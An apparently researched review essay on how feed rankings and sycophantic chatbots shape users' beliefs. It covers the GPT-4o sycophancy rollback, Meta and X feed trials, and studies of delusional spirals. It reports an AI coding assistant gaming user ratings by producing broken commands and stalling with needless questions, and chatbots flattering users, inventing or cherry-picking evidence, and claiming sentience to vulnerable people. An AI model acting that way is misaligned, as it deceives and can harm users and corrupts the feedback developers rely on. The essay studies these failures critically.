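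The chatbot also learned to say goodbye too early, because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. This is a fairly harmless example of a model exploiting its reward, and it shortened conversations instead of prolonging them. The researchers broke down the results by type of use but did not report whether vulnerable users received different advice.

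Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, offers a closer parallel to the booking experiment. It retrains the assistant on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, the assistant learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Putting off an edit avoids a bad rating, much as talking a user out of a trip does.

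Outsiders can exploit this kind of training too. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that users with no special access can use a small amount of malicious feedback to spread false information through a model's answers.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in a deployed chatbot is the sycophantic update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

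OpenAI's second account, published on 2 May, describes several changes made at once. The company added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how it used newer data and memory, which stores information about a user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also added to sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

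Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Results from tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when users' ratings were good. It also planned to let some users opt in to an early trial, and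 said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The episode supports the simulations' findings that optimising for approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic and that a company's usual tests can miss the change. It is weaker evidence that ratings alone caused the sycophancy, since OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that separates their effects. In the simulations, by contrast, ratings were the main source of reward, and the researchers had designed the users who gave them.

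OpenAI's accounts also contain no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people or that users' preferences changed. The flattery was noticeable enough for the company to act within days. The behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced when 2% of users were exploitable would be much harder to spot, so the quick rollback is weak evidence that a company would catch it.

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people later regret, but it could also give a system a reason to change its users, as counting tomorrow's click does in the two-day example. The effect depends largely on how a company measures satisfaction. If it asked people a month later whether the advice was sound, a chatbot that had encouraged a bad decision would score worse, at least if they had come to see the decision as bad. Han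 and colleagues suggest retention as a possible future signal, but like the return visits OpenAI tracks, it would not separate usefulness from habit.

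## Do feeds change political beliefs?

Several teams have randomly assigned tens of thousands of Americans to different feeds and later surveyed their political attitudes. The trials on Facebook and Instagram found almost no change, while trials on X found small changes.

Many of these trials measure affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees.

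### The 2020 election experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to run experiments on consenting users around the 2020 US presidential election. The three best-known trials ran from 24 September to 23 December. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) removed all reshared posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) ranked all posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, including posts that weren't about politics.

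Two later papers report further trials from the same election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* tested removing political adverts for six weeks. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) tested removing posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation.

Some of the table's sample sizes come from Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), and some of its exposure figures come from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

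| Change to the feed | Participants | What people saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources up by over two-thirds, uncivil content down by almost half | No detectable change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No detectable change |
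| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 36.2% of content from such sources, against 53.7% in the control group | No detectable change on eight measures |
| No political adverts | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | No political adverts | No detectable change |
| No posts from untrustworthy sources | Nearly 16,000 in total | About 70% less content from such sources | No detectable change |

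People with a chronological feed also spent much less time on the platforms. People whose feeds had no reshared posts knew less about the news, which Guess attributed to reshared content coming more often from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. In the trial on like-minded sources, posts from the other political side increased only modestly, and sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space.

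A null result is informative only if the trial could have detected an effect. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more on each of their eight measures, which included belief in false claims and opinions of the candidates. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effects of the three 2023 trials on affective polarisation below 0.03 SD.

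The trial on untrustworthy sources changed very little of what most people saw. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calculates that the trial removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. Nearly 80% of the content from these sources went to 23% of Facebook users. Attitudes did not change among the heaviest consumers either, though the estimates for them are less precise. Rizoiu points out that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so the trial could not remove falsehoods from sources they had missed.

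### The dispute over Meta's role

Under the terms of the collaboration, Meta could reject a research design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not block publication. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as independent observer, called the studies rigorous and transparent. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and thought Meta had influenced the agenda enough to reduce the researchers' independence.

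A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) made a more specific criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to make false claims of voter fraud less visible, so the control group was not using Facebook's ordinary feed for much of the trial. Using a separate Meta dataset, the researchers estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

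This matters most for Guess and colleagues' finding that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which could suggest that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation. If the emergency changes lowered the share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the trial and did not affect the chronological feed, then without those changes the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less than the chronological one. This calculation is rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and the changes did not cover the whole trial.

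The effect of the emergency changes on the attitude results is less clear. If the changes also removed posts that would have made the control group more hostile, the trial compared two fairly calm feeds and may have missed an effect of the ordinary ranking. But the changes also widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the groups, and the groups' attitudes still did not diverge.

Guess and colleagues replied that their results applied to the ranking Facebook used at the time and stood by their conclusions. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly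 mentioned the changes, and that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate.

The trials are still good evidence that these particular changes had little effect on attitudes over three months in late 2020. They are much weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking at other times, and Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of the emergency changes.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

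*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run without the platform's cooperation. In July 2023, the researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 participants completed the final survey, and about 85% of them said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

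X already let users choose between a chronological and a ranked feed, so the trial was two experiments. It measured the effect of switching the ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and of switching it off for people who had been using the ranked feed. Only 24% of participants, about 1,200 people, began on the chronological feed, and the results for switching the ranking on come from them.

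| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of opinions on policy and current news | 0.12 SD more conservative | No significant change |
| Priority given to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | Up 4.7 percentage points | No significant change |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | Up 5.5 points | No significant change |
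| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | Up 7.4 points | No significant change |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |
| Engagement with X | Up 0.14 SD | No significant change |

An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of conservatism to about the 55th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be quite small. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The experiment on switching off had about three times as many participants, so a small sample does not explain why it found no effect.

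To see what the ranking promoted, the researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The types of account differed more, with news organisations supplying 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one, and political activists supplying 21.5% and 27.3%. The trial does not show whether anyone at X intended the conservative tilt. An earlier study had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

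### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Suppose the ranked feed shows the woman with the parking question a post by a campaigner against the charge, and she starts following the campaigner. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she will still see the campaigner's posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts she follows.

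The researchers could check this for 2,387 participants who shared their account names. Of those who had stayed on the chronological feed, 8.0% followed conservative accounts, compared with 11.7% of those who had switched the ranking on. Conservative activists accounted for the whole increase in follows of political activists. The researchers then examined everyone's chronological feed, whichever feed they had been assigned. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched the ranking on. Switching the ranking off did not change whom people followed.

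This is a plausible mechanism, but the chronological users had chosen their original feed. They were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have been to college. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to new content. A stronger test would randomly assign newly registered users to a feed before they had followed anyone.

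### Moving hostile posts up or down

In the X trial, people switched between the company's own feeds, which differ in many ways. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed, and a language model scored the political posts on eight factors, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

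The study ran two parallel experiments with 1,256 participants over ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left feeds unaltered for the first three days and changed them for the next seven. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. Participants then rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which increased exposure by 23%. Participants rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder.

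Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but chance would be unlikely to produce effects of similar size in opposite directions. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 when the researchers asked about them within the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly.

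The study shows that a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that engagement optimisation does so. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with the 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues, in which Twitter's ranking selected angrier political tweets. The results may differ because Twitter's ranking weighted replies heavily, whereas Piccardi and colleagues compared reposts and likes among other measures.

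### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. It assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

Two alternatives ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added posts from credible news organisations of varied political leanings.

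Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between the parties on the feeling thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Only two rankings had significant effects individually. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD, and moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced it by 0.042 SD.

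The changes in time spent were small and differed between platforms. Use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Since people spent more time on X when outsiders rearranged its feed, X's own ranking apparently left room for improvement even by a commercial measure. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. Adding news was among the alternatives with the largest declines, and it did not make participants measurably better informed. A ranking that reduces hostility may therefore still be one that users like less.

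The result on polarisation is only just significant at the 5% level. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at that level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. All five rankings shifted polarisation in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five separate trials would provide, because the rankings shared a control group. Many people also dropped out, with 16,823 completing the first survey and 3,739 the last. The researchers found no sign that the dropout rate differed between groups.

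### What trials on individuals miss

A trial that changes a few thousand feeds leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. People on the chronological feed in 2020 still read posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. If everyone's feed changed, politicians, journalists and ordinary users might write differently to suit it. Stray and colleagues expect this would make their rankings more effective. That is plausible, but their trial could not test it.

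*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) estimates one kind of collective effect using a model of political debate on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determines which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, and the other determines whether the user retweets them. The researchers fitted the model to real retweets month by month, then simulated a switch to a chronological feed.

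The study measured segregation by modularity, which is high when sources fall into clusters whose audiences barely overlap. When all users switched to the chronological feed, segregation fell in every simulation, by 0.11 on average. When only a tenth switched, it fell in 86% of simulations. Users also spread their attention over more sources, while retweets fell by 1.5 per user a month. A trial that surveys individuals would miss this kind of change because the change is in how audiences overlap.

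The simulation does not model beliefs, though, so less segregated audiences might still hold the same views as before. It also assumes that politicians and outlets keep posting as they did, whereas Stray and colleagues expect them to adapt. Users in the model can stop retweeting a source but cannot add a new one. Gauthier and colleagues found that new follows were central to the effect on X, so the model omits what may be the most important way a feed changes opinions.

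### Why do the trials disagree?

The trials differed in the persistence of earlier effects, the platform, the outcome measured and the size of the change, which could explain their results.

Persistence explains why switching X's ranking on had an effect and switching it off did not. It may also explain why the trial of Facebook's chronological feed found no effect, since people there had already used the ranked feed. But the accounts people kept following cannot explain the result of the trial on like-minded sources, which pushed down posts from the friends, pages and groups people had already chosen. Persistence could explain that result only if people's opinions lasted after they stopped seeing the posts that had formed them. Piccardi and colleagues found that feelings towards the other party could change within a week, so persistence is at most a partial explanation.

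X is also much more political than Facebook. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. Yet switching the ranking off had no effect on X either, so the platform alone cannot explain the null result on Facebook. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to switch the ranking on for people new to Facebook.

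In naturalistic experiments on YouTube, Liu and colleagues (2025) also concluded that short-term exposure to "filter-bubble" recommendations, which keep people within one set of views, had limited effects on polarisation. Because the exposure was short, this is stronger evidence against a quick effect than against one that builds up over years. Stray and colleagues, who cite the experiments, caution that results from simulated platforms like these may not carry over to ordinary use.

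The results depend partly on which attitudes a trial measures. Participants in the X trial changed their opinions on current issues but not their party loyalty or their feelings about the parties. Opinions about a recent investigation may be easier to shift than an identity someone has held for decades. Affective polarisation did change when Piccardi and colleagues removed partisan hostility from the feed. The effects seem to depend on the content of the posts, since conservative posts changed opinions on policy and hostile posts changed feelings about opponents. However, the 2020 trials measured many kinds of attitude and found no change in any.

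The number of political posts a trial changed helps to explain those results. The trial on like-minded sources altered about 17.5% of the feed, but if 6.9% of those posts were political, altered political posts made up only about one in 80 posts in the feed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile political posts, which had made up about one in ten posts. Longer treatment did not obviously produce a larger effect. Six months of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed feelings by no more than a week of Piccardi and colleagues' treatment, although the two studies used different rankings and slightly different measures.

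The amount and kind of content changed seem to explain most of the null results from 2020, and persistence best explains the asymmetry on X. The difference between the trials that found an effect and those that did not is also smaller than it looks. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's reduction of 0.027 SD is within the 0.03 SD limit that the Integrity Institute gives for the Meta trials, so some of those trials may have missed an effect of similar size.

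### What a small average effect means

Small effects can add up on a large platform. Suppose X switched its ranking on for a million people like those in the trial who began on the chronological feed. A rise of 5.5 percentage points means about 55,000 more of them would consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable. The confidence interval runs from about 8,000 to 102,000 people.

That does not mean 55,000 people would change their vote, because partisanship did not change in the same trial. The average could reflect a slight shift in everyone, or a large shift in a few people while most did not move at all. An average of zero can also hide real changes, if a feed moves some people to the left and about as many to the right. A tilt in one direction, like the one on X in 2023, does not cancel out, so it could matter more in a close vote even if nobody became more hostile.

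Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects they measured with about three years of rising affective polarisation in the United States, and Stray and colleagues compare theirs with two and a half years. These comparisons sound large because polarisation has risen slowly, by roughly 0.6 degrees a year. They do not show that feeds caused the rise, which began decades before Facebook.

The Integrity Institute puts the total rise over 40 years at 1.1 SD, dozens of times the largest effect in the Meta trials. It argues that those trials can't rule out a substantial contribution from social media, because they changed only part of what people saw, and only for a short time. But it also sees other reasons to doubt that the contribution was large. Multiplying a trial's effect by years of use would not reliably estimate that contribution, because the effect may level off, fade or spread to people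 who never use the platform.

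## What do agreeable chatbots do to beliefs?

In the feed trials, researchers changed which existing posts people saw. A chatbot writes its reply after the user has said what she thinks, so it can produce evidence to support her view. If the woman with the parking question types that the charge will close shops, an agreeable chatbot can list reasons why it would. It can also give a neighbour who thinks the opposite reasons why it wouldn't.

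Search engines can already reinforce a user's beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of someone who searches for the health risks of caffeine and gets pages about risks. But a search engine can only return existing pages, while a chatbot generates new text to suit each belief. *AI Pandering*, a study that used political personas, found that chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts.

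### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths argue that such replies can mislead even someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She only has to mistake the chatbot's examples for a fair sample of the world, when the chatbot generated them as if her guess were true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of towns that introduced parking charges lost shops if the charges close shops, and 40% did if they don't. The woman thinks both equally likely and asks for an example. A town that lost shops should raise her belief that charges close shops from 50% to 60%, and a town that didn't should lower it to 40%.

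If charges do close shops and the chatbot picks towns at random, her belief after one example will average 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. It has moved slightly towards the truth, and further examples will move it more.

An agreeable chatbot instead picks towns to match whichever possibility she names. People who think the two possibilities equally likely will name each half the time, so half the examples will be towns that lost shops. The average belief stays at 50%, whatever the truth is. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds generally if people name each possibility with the probability they assign to it.

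Each person still becomes surer. If the woman keeps saying that charges close shops, 50 examples will typically include 30 towns that lost shops and 20 that did not. If she took these as a fair sample, she would become 98% sure she was right. Her neighbour, who started with the opposite guess, would become 98% sure of the opposite, though only one of them can be right. The mistake is like counting ten posts from one rumour as independent, except that the shared source is the reader's own opinion.

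### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. They tend to guess something too narrow, such as "increases by two", and then test it only on sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12.

In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the new sequences. The researchers recruited 557 people for three rounds each. In every round, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

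| How the chatbot supplied sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

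A fifth chatbot, which had instructions to praise participants' thinking, led 11.8% of them to the rule.

The default chatbot had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed guesses. It raised confidence only a little, and most of the contrast with random sequences comes from the large fall in confidence among people who saw them. Random sequences showed people that their first guess was wrong, even if most never found the right one. Sequences chosen to contradict a guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because a sequence like 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps".

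Some of the comparisons are uncertain. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant. People also dropped out at different rates. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

The task also differed from most conversations. It took about five minutes, nothing important depended on it, and the chatbot was the only source of evidence. Someone asking about a parking charge may already hold a strong view, which could make her harder to persuade. She can also read the council's report, and the chatbot may mention facts she did not ask for.

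### A model of delusional spirals

Some users have become certain of outlandish things over weeks of conversation, which a five-minute game cannot reproduce. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate conversations of a hundred rounds about a claim that is in fact false. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion on the claim. The more strongly she believes it, the more likely she is to say that it is true.
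2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, making whichever statement would most increase her confidence in the opinion she just gave, even if it has to invent the statement. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

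The simulated user starts out 50% sure of the false claim. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π and counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever she became at least 99% sure of it. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was already significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half of all conversations, because the outcome then depended only on which opinion she stated first. The spiral is a side effect of the chatbot validating her statements one at a time, since it isn't programmed to convince her of anything.

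Forbidding false statements reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to report. If 40% of all facts favour the false claim and the chatbot has two to choose from, at least one will favour it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). With ten facts, this rises to more than 99%.

Warning users also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. If it flatters her constantly, she notices and stops learning from it. At moderate levels, with π between 0.1 and 0.5, she still has more catastrophic spirals than with an impartial chatbot, because she cannot fully tell whether a run of supportive replies means that she is right or that the chatbot is flattering her. A sycophantic chatbot that selects true facts misleads her more often than one that invents evidence,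 probably because the selection is harder to detect.

Even so, the warning helps more than the paper's title suggests. A user with an accurate picture of the chatbot is well calibrated, so when she is 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if she starts at 50%, she can become that sure of a false claim in only about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The very high rates occur only when she wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

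Suspicion may protect real users less than it protects ideal reasoners. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but spiralled further anyway.

In other ways the model probably overstates the danger. Its simulated user has no friends, newspapers or experience to correct her, and she discusses the same claim a hundred times. Chandra and colleagues also suggest that π is between 50% and 70% for leading models, based on a test in which chatbots deferred to users in 58% of cases. Prithvi Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that this figure includes cases where the user was right, when even an impartial chatbot should give way. Models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

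### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some talked to a version instructed to validate their views, some to a version instructed to question them, and some to the ordinary model. A control group talked about cats and dogs. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5, the topics were abortion, immigration and healthcare.

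According to Iyer, the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points. The ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The results are therefore stronger evidence about chatbots instructed to agree than about the chatbots people normally use.

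The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy, flattering the user and giving her one-sided facts. Chatbots that supplied facts changed how extreme people's attitudes were, depending on whether the facts supported or challenged those attitudes. Without facts, agreeing and disagreeing chatbots did not differ in their effect on extremity. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. A list of ruined shops is therefore more likely to change the woman's view on parking than praise for her question, though the praise may please her.

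### Personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people's judgements of their own behaviour. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

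The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

People who had talked to the approving chatbot about a real conflict felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Telling people that a human had written the reply did not change its effect on their judgement.

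These experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) did include a chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one of its five studies lasted three weeks. But that study examined how people approach close relationships, so it does not show whether false beliefs build up over that time.

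### Why users prefer agreement

People seldom recognise agreement as a bias. In Rathje and colleagues' study, participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". They also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Sycophancy can therefore raise engagement, which helps explain why training on users' ratings encourages it.

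People seem to like agreement better than criticism, but not to want more of it than chatbots already provide. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared a typical chatbot with a more sycophantic one, and people found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This is compatible with the result from Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's side, but they found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

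### When a sycophantic chatbot still informs

Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is the best evidence against the idea that sycophancy always entrenches people's views. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either straight away or after talking for about three minutes to the typical chatbot or the more sycophantic one.

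The typical chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Chatting with it still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chat.

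This is probably because slanted advice can still be informative. More than a third of the considerations the typical chatbot raised went against the user, and on tasks with a correct answer it made people 0.12 SD more accurate. Users may also expect some flattery and allow for it. In the number game, by contrast, an agreeable chatbot contributed little except sequences that fitted the user's guess. The most important factor seems to be how much of a reply would have been the same if the user had said the opposite.

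This experiment provides good evidence about brief advice, but little about someone who spends months developing a private theory with a chatbot. Few people are very attached to an investment exercise, and no participant returned to the same subject day after day.

### Reports of delusions

Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another chatbot user, Brooks, believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, a support organisation called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, and reports have linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

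*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched human judgement 78% of the time in a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas, for instance by calling an idea the basis of a multibillion-dollar business. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a sentient being, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

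Conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. People already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to write or receive such messages, so this does not show that the messages kept them talking.

The logs cannot be used to estimate how common delusions are, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm, partly through the Human Line Project, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such counts exclude people who never seek help.

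Company data cover far more people, but in less detail. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 560,000 people. The estimate depends on automated detection and includes people who were ill before they used a chatbot.

The direction of cause is hard to establish for the same reason. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night, so the log would contain signs of the illness as well as anything that made it worse. Delusions have also long involved the technology of their time. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Sycophancy in the logs is weak evidence of cause by itself, because ordinary conversations also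 contain plenty of it.

A causal role is still plausible. *DelusionEval* (2026) surveys clinical literature that proposes feedback loops between user and chatbot, and Chandra and colleagues' model also works through such a loop. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing these logs with those of similar people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well. Companies could also check whether signs of delusion became more common after they released a more sycophantic model, since users do not choose when a model is updated.

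### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought such beliefs served emotional or social needs and would resist evidence.

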